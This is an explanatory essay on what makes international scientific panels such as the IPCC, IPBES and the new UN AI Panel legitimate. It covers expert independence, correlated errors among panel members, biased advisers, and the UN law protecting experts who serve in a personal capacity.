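# The legitimacy of international scientific panels: excellence, independence and members who serve in a personal capacity

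## What scientific advisory bodies are and what makes them legitimate

An international scientific panel is a group of experts whom governments ask to report on what research shows about a problem that crosses borders, such as climate change, the loss of species or artificial intelligence (AI). It can advise governments but cannot make anyone accept its findings. On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appointed the 40 members of the newest such body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN AI Panel), over the objection of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Cyprus's representative, speaking at the meeting for the European Union and 15 other countries, called on the members, "serving in their personal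 capacity", to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which she described as "essential to its legitimacy". The United Kingdom's representative said that the Panel's legitimacy and the use of its reports would depend on trust in its independence, rigour and integrity and in its ability to reflect diverse perspectives. He asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed.

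Such a panel produces a scientific assessment, a report that informs decisions by judging what existing research shows rather than by doing new research. Most of the work is in the judging. On climate change, for example, scientists publish thousands of papers every year, of uneven quality and with conflicting results, and somebody has to decide which findings hold up and how firmly. A minister could commission a separate review to check the panel's assessment, but would then have to trust the people who wrote that review. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, observe that people who cannot evaluate information for themselves judge it "by proxy". They look at how the experts went about the work, who took part and which organisations stood behind it. They are also readier to find a claim credible when others already do. For a government that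 cannot evaluate the research itself, the way a panel chooses its experts and protects them from pressure is therefore a large part of the evidence that its conclusions are sound.

### Three bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to give political leaders periodic assessments of climate change, its risks and possible responses. It has 195 member states and has completed six assessment reports, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2023. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains that each report has one volume on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis of the three. Each of these comes with a summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. The reports are written for governments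 at every level, and negotiators rely on them in international climate talks. For the seventh report, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 111 countries, out of 3,771 nominees. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for the coming year but again put off deciding when the seventh report will appear.

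The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does a similar job for living nature and for what people get from it, such as pollination and clean water. According to IPBES's *Members and Observers*, 94 governments founded it in 2012. Others have joined since, and any UN member state may. Its founders modelled it on the IPCC, although IPBES is not itself a UN body, according to *IPBES* in the South African newspaper The Citizen. Like the IPCC, it does no original research and writes for governments, which use its assessments to make policy that protects biodiversity. It differs from the IPCC in assessing Indigenous and local knowledge alongside published science, a practice described in *IPBES-12*, a briefing from CIEEM, a professional body for ecologists. This bears on legitimacy because it widens the circle of people whose knowledge counts as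 evidence.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar body for AI, an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI", two years before governments created the UN AI Panel in August 2025. The paper listed the IPCC and IPBES as comparable institutions and named politicisation among the main difficulties the commission would face. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs the UN AI Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel is smaller and simpler than the proposed commission. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 experts serve for three years in their personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, may add shorter briefs on particular themes, and do not cover military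 AI.

The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly appointed them as a list. The members released a Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after their appointment, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The Panel presents its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that the Panel's co-chairs see the Preliminary Report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including the many whose countries develop no AI of their own. The governments of those countries are also the least able to check the report.

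### Members, authors and the seats they hold

The IPCC's members are governments, although people often speak of scientists as "members of the IPCC". The Panel consists of representatives of the member states, who take the major decisions in plenary sessions (IPCC, 2024). Individual scientists write the reports as volunteers. According to the IPCC's account of its structure, candidates are nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau, a group of 34 climate experts whom the governments elect. Bureau members then choose the authors. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, governments agree on the scope of an assessment, elect its scientific leaders, nominate authors, review the results and approve the summaries.

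Confusing the IPCC's members with its authors matters because "the IPCC decided" and "the IPCC found" usually refer to different people. The members are 195 states, whose officials decide on budgets, outlines and procedures by consensus. The authors assess the evidence. People who attack the IPCC as a political body and people who defend it as a scientific one therefore both have some basis for their view. A member of the UN AI Panel is an expert who works on the report, which is what most people expect "member" to mean.

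Seats on international scientific bodies can be divided into three kinds. A government representative, such as a delegate to an IPCC plenary, speaks for a state and follows its instructions. A delegate who objects to a sentence because the ministry at home dislikes it is doing the job properly. The second kind of seat is held by an expert whom a ministry has nominated, as ministries do with many IPCC authors. The nomination does not by itself determine what the expert may say afterwards. An expert serving in a personal capacity, the third kind, speaks for nobody else and takes no instructions from any government or employer. All 40 members of the UN AI Panel serve in a personal capacity.

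Experts who serve in a personal capacity speak for themselves, even if a government nominated them. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states, so an expert may join the UN AI Panel with a ministry's backing. Members may also come from government work. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists government among their backgrounds, along with universities, companies, civil society and international organisations.

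Outsiders may doubt that a member is independent even if the member formally serves in a personal capacity. At the February meeting, Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but voiced "serious reservations" about the expert whom Russia had nominated. He alleged that the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and spoke of a potential conflict of interest. The complaint was that formal status alone could not show that the expert was independent, though nobody suggested that the expert sat as Russia's delegate.

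### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy has two senses, and the February speeches illustrate both. In the normative sense, a panel is legitimate if it is competent, independent and fair enough that people ought to accept it as an authority. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people do accept it, for whatever reason. The EU's speaker talked mostly about qualities the Panel should have, and the UK's mostly about whether others would trust it to have them.

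A scientific panel can deserve trust without having it, and the reverse is also possible. A government may dismiss a careful panel's findings because acting on them would be expensive, while a panel of pliable experts may be widely trusted until somebody looks into how it works. Being trusted and deserving trust also require different evidence. A survey of officials can show that they trust a panel, but not whether they should.

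Political scientists also divide legitimacy by where in the process it comes from. Fritz Scharpf, writing about democratic government and the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which depends on whether decisions reflect what people want, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether decisions solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process in between and depends on whether those in charge work openly, answer for what they do and listen to the people affected. Neither was writing about scientific panels, but the scheme fits them fairly well. A panel's input covers who its experts are, who picked them, and which countries and disciplines they come from. Its throughput includes peer review, the disclosure of interests and the treatment of disagreement. Its output is its reports, which may or may not be correct or help people make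 decisions.

Scientific panels find it harder than governments to earn legitimacy through output, though, because a ministry that needs an assessment cannot tell whether it is correct when it arrives. Cash and colleagues note that credibility can change once users are able to ask whether the scientists got it right, and readers can now compare IPCC reports going back to 1990 with what the climate has since done. The UN AI Panel has produced only one preliminary report, so for now its legitimacy has to rest mainly on input and process. Failures of process may do more damage than failures of input. Schmidt thought that strong input can partly make up for weak output, and vice versa, whereas good process adds little legitimacy and bad process (secrecy, incompetence, favouritism) undermines the other two.

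### Credibility, salience and fairness

Cash and colleagues offer a scheme specifically for scientific advice, which they build up from a case in which one scientist advises one decision maker. The scientist has to know what the decision maker is trying to decide, or the answer will be useless however sound it is. They call this salience, the relevance of information to a choice that somebody faces. A farmer who wants to know when the rains will come gets little from a forecast of how much will fall. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the decision maker has to work out whom to believe. This is a question of credibility, which is whether the audience finds the claims scientifically plausible and technically adequate. If there is also a second decision maker with other interests, each will want to know whether the scientists took their concerns seriously or only the other side's.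 The third attribute is therefore legitimacy, which means that people perceive the process as unbiased and fair, and as one that considers their values and circumstances.

They use "legitimacy" more narrowly than the EU speaker, who treated scientific excellence as part of what makes a panel legitimate. They would put excellence under credibility and keep "legitimacy" for perceived fairness. Their usage is also sociological, in that all three attributes are judgements that audiences make by different standards. The same report can therefore be credible in one capital and not in another.

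The main claim is that advice influences decisions only if it meets some threshold on all three attributes with several audiences at once, so doing very well on two does not make up for failing on the third. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a predecessor of IPBES's work, as a failure of salience because the governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had trouble with fairness. Its designers had concentrated on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, and people from developing countries began to ask why the assessment included so few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

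The evidence for this comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of groundwater in the American Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. In south-west Nebraska, for example, farmers and water managers supplied the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the aquifer. Government and university scientists built the models, and local intermediaries who were accountable to both sides kept them talking. Several water districts in Texas lacked such links, and although they were ready to regulate pumping, they had no models to convince their constituents.

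These cases make the scheme plausible, but they are very different from 195 governments arguing over a climate report. The scheme also has a logical weakness, because Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and vary by issue but don't say where they lie. Anyone can therefore explain a failure afterwards by declaring that one attribute fell short. The scheme seems better as a checklist than as a theory for predicting which panels will succeed.

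This framework has still spread. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) restated it more briefly, and governments adopted its three attributes when they designed IPBES. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the same attributes to committees that advise on health, but renames credibility "quality".

### When a gain in one costs another

For the design of panels, the most important part of the scheme is its account of trade-offs. If officials take part in the work, scientists learn which questions are worth answering, and salience rises. But outsiders may then suspect that politics has distorted the science, and credibility falls. Separating the scientists from officials tends to do the opposite. Keeping out sceptics and experts with unorthodox views may protect credibility, but those excluded and their supporters may call the process unfair.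 These trade-offs are not inevitable. When scientists from developing countries join an assessment that northern scientists have dominated, the report can gain missing knowledge, better questions and a wider sense of ownership together. Still, Cash and colleagues admit that they have found no formula for the balance.

The negotiations over the UN AI Panel centered on how much influence governments should have over it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before becoming a research fellow in Washington, describes them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). His former bloc wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance. Northern governments fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented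 one side, so his account may be slightly biased, but the reasoning on both sides is easy to reconstruct. A government with few AI researchers of its own might well think such a link made the Panel fairer, since without it the Panel would be one more place where others decide which AI problems count. A government worried about censorship would trust the Panel less, seeing it as compromised from the start if 193 states could influence it.

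The IPCC and IPBES give governments a much larger role, which makes them slower. By Oweke's figures, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle takes three, although the long cycles also leave time for thorough review. The UN AI Panel can move faster, partly because its findings need no UN review or approval. But no government has agreed to those findings, so any government can easily disown them.

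Governments also set almost no working rules for the Panel, which Oweke attributes to their failure to agree on anything more detailed. The 40 members therefore had to write their own, as the UK had urged them to do in February. On 19 June, less than two weeks before the Preliminary Report came out, the EU's delegate was still asking the co-chairs how the Panel resolves scientific disagreements among its members and how the report would reflect them (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026).

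## Why independent judgements are worth more than dependent ones

The value of the UN AI Panel's joint opinion depends on how likely its 40 members are to make the same mistakes. Different mistakes tend to cancel out, but if all the members trust the same flawed study, a government learns little more from 40 experts than from one. The members' motives also matter, because people who want something from a listener tend to slant what they say. The argument about shared mistakes comes from probability theory, while the argument about motives comes from economics and is the stronger reason for having members serve in a personal capacity.

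### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. He considered a group that chooses by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. In the modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), every member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and whether one member is right is no clue to whether another is. Under these assumptions a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. (The groups have odd numbers of members, so that votes cannot tie.)

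If three members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 members the figure is 75%, and with 41 it is 90%. But by the same theorem, if the evidence is so misleading that each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 41 independent members will be right about 10% of the time, so a government would do better to ask one of them at random.

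Much of the gain depends on members voting independently. If all 41 members follow the same briefing paper, and it is right 60% of the time, they are right 60% of the time too. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a simple model of the cases in between, in which all the members copy one common vote with some probability and otherwise vote independently. If they copy half the time, the majority of 41 is right about 75% of the time (midway between 60% and 90%), and adding members can never raise that above 80%. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can keep its advantage when votes are correlated, provided that the average correlation is low enough. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a jury whose votes are positively correlated can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size.

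Keeping the members apart would not make them independent in this sense. Jurors who have never met will still reach the same wrong verdict if the same witness lies convincingly to all of them. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that many expert panels have the same problem because their members all work from one body of evidence. However many members a panel has, the majority will be right only about as often as that evidence points to the right answer.

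### How many experts 40 members are worth

Governments often want an estimate from a panel rather than a yes or no. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts a group of dependent ones is worth. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, none consistently too high or too low, and their errors have the same variance (the average squared error). Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. At r = 0, one expert's error does not help predict another's, and at r = 1 the errors are identical.

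The variance of the experts' average is then the variance of a single expert's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts, r is zero and the multiplier is just 1/m. Setting the two multipliers equal gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For example, with 40 members and r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8, and 40 divided by 8.8 is about 4.5.

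| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 members | 40 members | 400 members | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

At r = 0.2, expanding the panel from 40 to 400 experts would add the equivalent of less than half an independent expert. Cutting r to 0.05 would triple the value of the existing 40. Readers can easily miss the effect of shared errors, because they make experts' estimates similar, and similar estimates look like certainty. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, warns that the spread of such forecasts may considerably understate the real uncertainty.

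The formula is exact only when every pair of experts is equally correlated, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes when deriving it for teams of AI agents. It also measures the precision of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. In the copying example above, r is 0.5, so by the formula the 41 members are equivalent to about two independent experts. Yet their majority is right 75% of the time, more often than a majority of three independent members.

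Economic forecasts show how large r can be in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied a long-running American survey that has had about 40 participants since 1990. They averaged the forecasts of random groups of up to 20 participants and compared the squared error with that of a single forecaster. Nearly all of the gain from averaging came from the first five to ten people, after which the error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. In Clemen and Winkler's formula, those levels correspond to an r of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, so 40 forecasters were worth about 1.2 independent ones on growth and 1.6 on inflation.

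Forecasters' errors are especially likely to be correlated, because a shock that nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. Errors should be less correlated on a panel that judges existing research. Nobody knows how much less for the UN AI Panel, which has no track record from which to calculate r.

### Where the shared errors come from

Experts can share errors because they use the same data, had the same training, or answer to the same employer or government. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of pieces of evidence, plus some random error. Two experts' opinions correlate more closely when the pieces of evidence themselves point the same way, when the experts weight them similarly, and when there is less random error. The correlation within the evidence proved to be central. (A low correlation is therefore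 not always a good sign, since careless experts will also disagree.)

Rules about members' status do not change the evidence they rely on. According to UN Transcripts, Ressa said at a press briefing on 1 July that only developers can watch AI systems behave in the real world, and that "everyone else gets what they choose to share". A misleading disclosure by a large developer would mislead both a professor in Kampala and a government scientist in Seoul, whatever capacity they served in. The Panel also drew on an existing synthesis, the AI safety report that Bengio chaired. This saved time, but any mistake in that report could pass to all 40 members.

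Shared training also makes judgements less independent. A person who joins a panel in a personal capacity still brings the methods and assumptions of a discipline, and the remedy is to choose people from several disciplines. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in small groups, but that the type whose members share the least error should dominate in large ones. An experiment with AI models suggests that choosing people with different employers is not enough either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on the same language questions, and their errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent judges.

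Serving in a personal capacity can reduce the influence of employers and governments, because a member who takes no instructions has one fewer reason to weight the evidence as colleagues do. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation r is 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from shared data and training and 0.2 from common employers and funders. Removing the whole 0.2 would make 40 members worth 3.1 independent experts instead of 2.0. A ban on instructions would remove less than that, since members keep their salaries and research grants.

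The probability argument supports varied evidence and varied training more strongly than it supports having members serve in a personal capacity. Ressa counted 37 countries among the 40 members in July (she had said 33 in June), so very few of the 780 possible pairs of members share a government. Even if every member followed orders from home, many of the resulting errors would point in different directions. Instructions push errors in the same direction only when one government controls many members or when many governments want the same thing.

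### Advisers with an interest in the answer

Considering advisers' motives strengthens the case for having members serve in a personal capacity. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what a listener can learn from an adviser whose goals differ slightly from the listener's. In the standard version of their model, only the adviser knows a certain number, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The number could represent the seriousness of some risk from AI. The listener wants the level of regulation to equal this number, while the adviser wants it to be higher by b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual level and the one they want. The adviser can claim anything without penalty, the listener cannot check the claim, and both know all this.

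If the listener took exact figures at face value, the adviser would add b to them. The listener would expect this and subtract b, so the adviser would add more, and exact figures would soon convey nothing. Rough categories can still convey information. Crawford and Sobel showed that the adviser can convey at most N distinguishable messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. That makes 7 messages at b = 0.01, 3 at b = 0.05 and 1 from b = 0.25 upwards. A single message conveys no information, because the adviser sends it whatever the truth is.

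At b = 0.05 the three messages mean "low" (below 0.133), "middling" (0.133 to 0.467) and "high" (above 0.467). The listener responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.133 would therefore like regulation of 0.183. "Low" would lead to 0.067 and "middling" to 0.3, which miss 0.183 by the same amount, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. The "low" range is also the narrowest, so an adviser who wants strict regulation is most informative when reporting that a risk is small.

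When a delegate is under instruction, the ministry sets the delegate's bias, b. Releasing the delegate from instructions could lower b, and a fall from 0.25 to 0.05 would turn a useless adviser into one who can tell low, middling and high risks apart. This benefit would exist even if members' errors were unrelated, because each of forty delegates with different agendas would be less informative than a member free to report what they think. But an expert's own convictions and hopes of a future job also contribute to b, and serving in a personal capacity doesn't remove them.

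Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the recipient of advice cannot check it. A panel publishes its evidence, so readers who can check a claim can worry less about the motives behind it. The model fits better for governments that cannot check.

### When rivals agree

A listener who knows which way each adviser leans can also use that knowledge when weighing their agreement. If one adviser wants strict regulation and another wants almost none, and both report that a risk is high, the second adviser's report goes against their own preference. Two advisers who both want strict regulation might have reported a high risk whether or not it was true.

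In a hypothetical case, a government thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and asks two experts, each of whom endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If they err independently, both will endorse a true claim 81% of the time and a false one 9% of the time, so their joint endorsement makes the claim 90% likely to be true. If they are allies who always endorse the same claims, the second endorsement adds no information and the probability is only 75%. If they are rivals, and whatever tempts one to endorse a false claim tends to put the other off, they might both endorse a false claim only 3% of the time. If they still both endorsed a true claim 81% of the time, their agreement would make the claim 96% likely to be true.

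According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that the Panel's members had found it "remarkably easy" to reach consensus across national lines on the overwhelming majority of issues. She said that scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and "arrived at the same place". She made the same point to reporters on 1 July, calling it the most surprising thing she had learned on the Panel.

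Serving in a personal capacity is meant to stop members from being rivals. If a Russian and a German scientist take no instructions and have read the same papers, their agreement is worth about as much as agreement among colleagues usually is. Their agreement would be worth more if they still leaned towards their governments, but the Panel would then be less independent than it is supposed to be. The co-chairs therefore cannot take full credit for both the Panel's independence and agreement between rivals.

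What the members agreed about also matters. Rival states have no obvious reason to dispute most findings about AI in farming or medicine, and military AI, where their interests clash most sharply, is outside the Panel's mandate. On many questions about AI, the sharper conflict may be between the companies that build it and the people who want to restrain them. Ressa acknowledged the pull of "a heavily industry-funded field", but easy agreement between nations doesn't show whether the members have resisted that pull. A joint finding by a developer's own scientists and its fiercest critics on the dangers of its models would be much stronger evidence.

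The members also worked together while forming their views. Bengio said in June that they drafted in seven working groups with access to one another's drafts and meetings, held weekly plenaries, and met in person in Madrid in April. He mentioned no stage at which members wrote down their own judgements before hearing anyone else's. An outsider therefore can't tell how far the evidence, rather than other members, persuaded them. Agreement is also easier when members can leave out the most contested claims. Ressa said that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and in July she called the report "the minimum we all agree on".

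Her claim still has some value, because forty people had the chance to object to each finding. That is decent evidence against gross errors and obvious national bias, but weak evidence on the points that experts dispute.

### What discussion does, and which questions qualify

Panel members can still benefit from talking to one another. Discussion makes their opinions more dependent, but it also lets them share evidence and correct mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that it usually improves individual judgement. The two effects can cancel out. When the 41 independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If discussion makes each of them right 80% of the time but also leads them to copy a common view half the time, their majority is still right about 90% of the time. If discussion improved their individual judgement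 by less, the majority would be right less often than before. A panel can keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by collecting members' judgements before they talk, which also leaves a record of how far they agreed at the start.

The jury theorem, the formula and Crawford and Sobel's model all assume that the question has a right answer. "How much will the average global temperature rise by 2100?" has one, although nobody knows it yet. Whether a country should accept some risk from AI in return for faster growth depends partly on what people value. On 1 July, Bengio distinguished truth from preferences and warned that mixing them distorts the truth. They are hard to separate in practice, because assessments also contain value judgements. When a panel calls a risk "serious", it is estimating how likely and how large the harm is, but also judging how much harm is too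 much. The mathematics gives no reason to think that 40 scientists would make that judgement better than 40 other people.

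## What it means to serve in a personal capacity

The General Assembly resolution that created the UN AI Panel describes its members as "serving in their personal capacity" but does not define the phrase or cover instructions, substitutes, dismissal or legal protection. Most of these gaps are filled by older UN law, namely a 1946 treaty, regulations that the Assembly adopted in 2002, and two advisory opinions of the International Court of Justice. Under that law, members work for the UN alone, and even their own governments must normally respect their immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over that work. The law gives much less protection to their jobs, grants and families.

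### Nomination, duties and removal

A government may nominate somebody for the UN AI Panel, but the General Assembly appoints the members. It approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2, for a term ending on 11 February 2029. A government has no further role after nominating a member. In some other expert bodies, governments stay in charge throughout. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, criticised the technical bodies that advise parties to the UN's climate and biodiversity treaties because governments fill them with their own representatives, who may know the subject well but cannot be counted on to depart from their government's position.

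The UN calls outsiders who carry out a task for it "experts on mission", as distinct from its staff and other officials. Under the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002), people can hold this status without signing a contract if a UN body gives them a function to perform. The Assembly's resolution does not mention the status, but Panel members very probably have it, since the Assembly set up the Panel "within the United Nations", appointed the members to write reports for it and excluded UN employees. The International Court of Justice also observed in 1989 that the UN treats people who sit on its committees in a personal capacity as experts on mission. This is an inference, and it would be tested only if somebody sued or arrested a member over the Panel's work.

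Experts on mission must promise in writing not to "seek or accept instructions" from any government or other source outside the UN, including their employers and funders. Under a separate confidentiality rule, they may not pass unpublished information to a government unless their duties normally involve doing so or the body that appointed them agrees. Read literally, this rule might require a Panel member to get permission from the whole General Assembly before showing a draft chapter to a ministry at home. Members may still ask officials for their opinions, and no rule can clearly separate hearing a ministry's opinion from following it.

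The ban applies only to sources "external to the Organization", so it does not stop the UN itself from giving instructions. Experts also promise to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". That promise is sensible for a mediator or an inspector but suits a scientist less well, because a true finding can embarrass a UN agency. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the governments negotiating the Panel wanted it to be independent of the UN too, since UN agencies compete for work on AI and sometimes give advice that serves their own mandates. If a UN official tried to dictate a finding, the 2002 regulations would not help a member refuse, but the resolution would give the member good grounds, because it requires candidates to commit to "scientific independence and integrity".

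If a ministry's delegate falls ill, it can send a colleague. The Assembly appointed 40 named people to the Panel and provided for no substitutes, and each member had to commit to taking a substantial part in its meetings, drafting and reviewing. But people who serve in a personal capacity can sometimes have substitutes. The executive board of the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme for cutting emissions through projects in developing countries, had ten members and ten alternates, all of whom served in a personal capacity. If a member of the UN committee that monitors discrimination against women leaves early, that member's country names another of its nationals, subject to the committee's approval, so the seat seems to belong partly to the country.

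No government can recall a Panel member whom it nominated. An official commentary on the 2002 regulations gives the power to end an expert's assignment to the Secretary-General or the appointing authority, which for the Panel is the Assembly. But the commentary has no legal force and gives no grounds or procedure for removal. Members of some other bodies are harder to remove because their colleagues must agree. On the International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members monitor the drug treaties, governments can dismiss a member only if nine members of the Board recommend it, and only because the person no longer meets the conditions for membership. On the UN Human Rights Committee, a member who has stopped doing the job loses the seat only if all the other members agree.

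Instead of dismissing members, the Assembly may take the simpler option of reconsidering the Panel's future at its 2027–28 session, before their terms end. The resolution also does not mention reappointment, so a member who hopes for a second term has some reason not to offend the governments that would vote on it.

### The same phrase on other bodies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convenes working groups to judge whether substances such as processed meat cause cancer. Members serve as individual scientists rather than as representatives of a government, an employer or an industry. The agency chooses them, and each group meets for about a week and then disbands. Representatives of health agencies may attend but do not draft the evaluation or vote on it. Because members serve briefly and do not stand for election, governments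 have few chances to reward or punish them through the appointment itself.

Governments nominate and elect the members of the Human Rights Committee, who also serve in a personal capacity. The Narcotics Control Board has a stricter rule about outside work, which bars members from holding any position during their terms that could impair their impartiality. A serving official might therefore have to leave a government job to join the Board, but the UN AI Panel's resolution does not require that.

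The European Union is setting up a scientific panel to help enforce its AI law. The European Commission (2025) plans to appoint 60 experts "in a personal capacity" for renewable two-year terms, with at least four-fifths of them from the EU and a few associated countries. They must be independent of any AI provider. The EU pays its experts, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*, whereas the UN AI Panel's members receive no fee and some of them work for AI companies. Serving in a "personal capacity" therefore means that a member is nobody's delegate, but the term does not specify who pays the member or whether the member works for a company that the panel assesses.

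### Dumitru Mazilu's report

The legal protection of members who serve in a personal capacity rests largely on the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who tried to write a report on human rights and youth. In 1984, Romania nominated him to a sub-commission of independent experts, and the UN Commission on Human Rights elected him. The sub-commission asked him for the report the next year. When it met in Geneva in August 1987, he was absent and there was no report. Romania told the UN that he had had a heart attack.

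The International Court of Justice's *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention* (1989) recounts what Mazilu wrote in the following months. He said that he had been in hospital twice, that he was willing to travel to Geneva but the authorities had refused him a permit, and that the UN's letters had not reached him. He also alleged that a foreign ministry commission had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily", that he had refused, and that he and his family had come under strong pressure. The UN's information centre in Bucharest tried to find him and failed. A Romanian diplomat warned that any UN investigation in Romania would be interference in the country's internal affairs.

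By then Mazilu's term on the sub-commission had ended and another Romanian had joined it, but the sub-commission still wanted the report from Mazilu. Romania argued that people who wrote occasional reports were not experts on mission, and that any privileges began only when an expert set off on a journey for the UN. If privileges had depended on travel, a government could have kept an expert unprotected by not letting them leave the country.

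The Court unanimously rejected this view on 15 December 1989. It advised that Section 22 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations covers anyone outside the UN's staff whom the UN entrusts with a mission, whether or not the work involves travel. Section 22 protects such experts from arrest, and from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in the course of their mission. It also protects their papers and their communications with the UN. Experts can invoke these rights against their country of nationality or residence, unless that country made a valid reservation to Section 22 when it joined the treaty.

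The Convention expressly denies government representatives such rights against their own country. It contains no similar exception for experts. The Court explained that experts' privileges exist to make them independent, and that every state, including the expert's own, has to respect that independence. This is the clearest legal difference between a delegate and a member who serves in a personal capacity.

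Romania had also claimed that Mazilu's illness left him without the "intellectual capacity" to write an objective report. The Court replied that it was for the UN to decide whether to keep him. A government therefore cannot remove an expert by declaring them unfit.

The ruling did less for Mazilu himself. The UN had asked only whether Section 22 applied to him, so the Court did not decide whether Romania had violated it. The opinion was not binding either, because Romania had never accepted the clause that makes such opinions decisive. In a separate opinion, Judge Shigeru Oda wrote that the Court should have paid more attention to Mazilu's inability to receive documents or travel. Mazilu had already got his report to Geneva "through various channels", and the UN circulated it in the summer of 1989. The Romanian regime fell a week after the Court ruled, so nobody found out whether it would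 have complied.

### Param Cumaraswamy's interview

Companies can also pressure experts by suing them. In 1994 the Commission on Human Rights appointed Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian jurist, to investigate threats to the independence of judges and lawyers around the world. The following year he told a British magazine that one Malaysian case looked like "a very obvious, perhaps even glaring example of judge-choosing", though he stressed that he had not finished investigating. Two companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia, and other plaintiffs followed. The damages sought, as listed in the International Court of Justice's *Difference Relating to Immunity from Legal Process of a Special Rapporteur* (1999), come to about 112 million US dollars.

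The Secretary-General informed Malaysia that Cumaraswamy had spoken as a UN expert and was immune. Malaysia's foreign minister then sent the trial court a certificate that left out this finding and in effect invited the judge to decide for herself whether he was immune. She called the Secretary-General's note merely "an opinion" and let the case go ahead. Malaysia's highest court refused to hear an appeal, describing Cumaraswamy as "an unpaid, part-time provider of information". That description could also apply to the UN AI Panel's members, who receive no UN salary and mostly have full-time jobs elsewhere.

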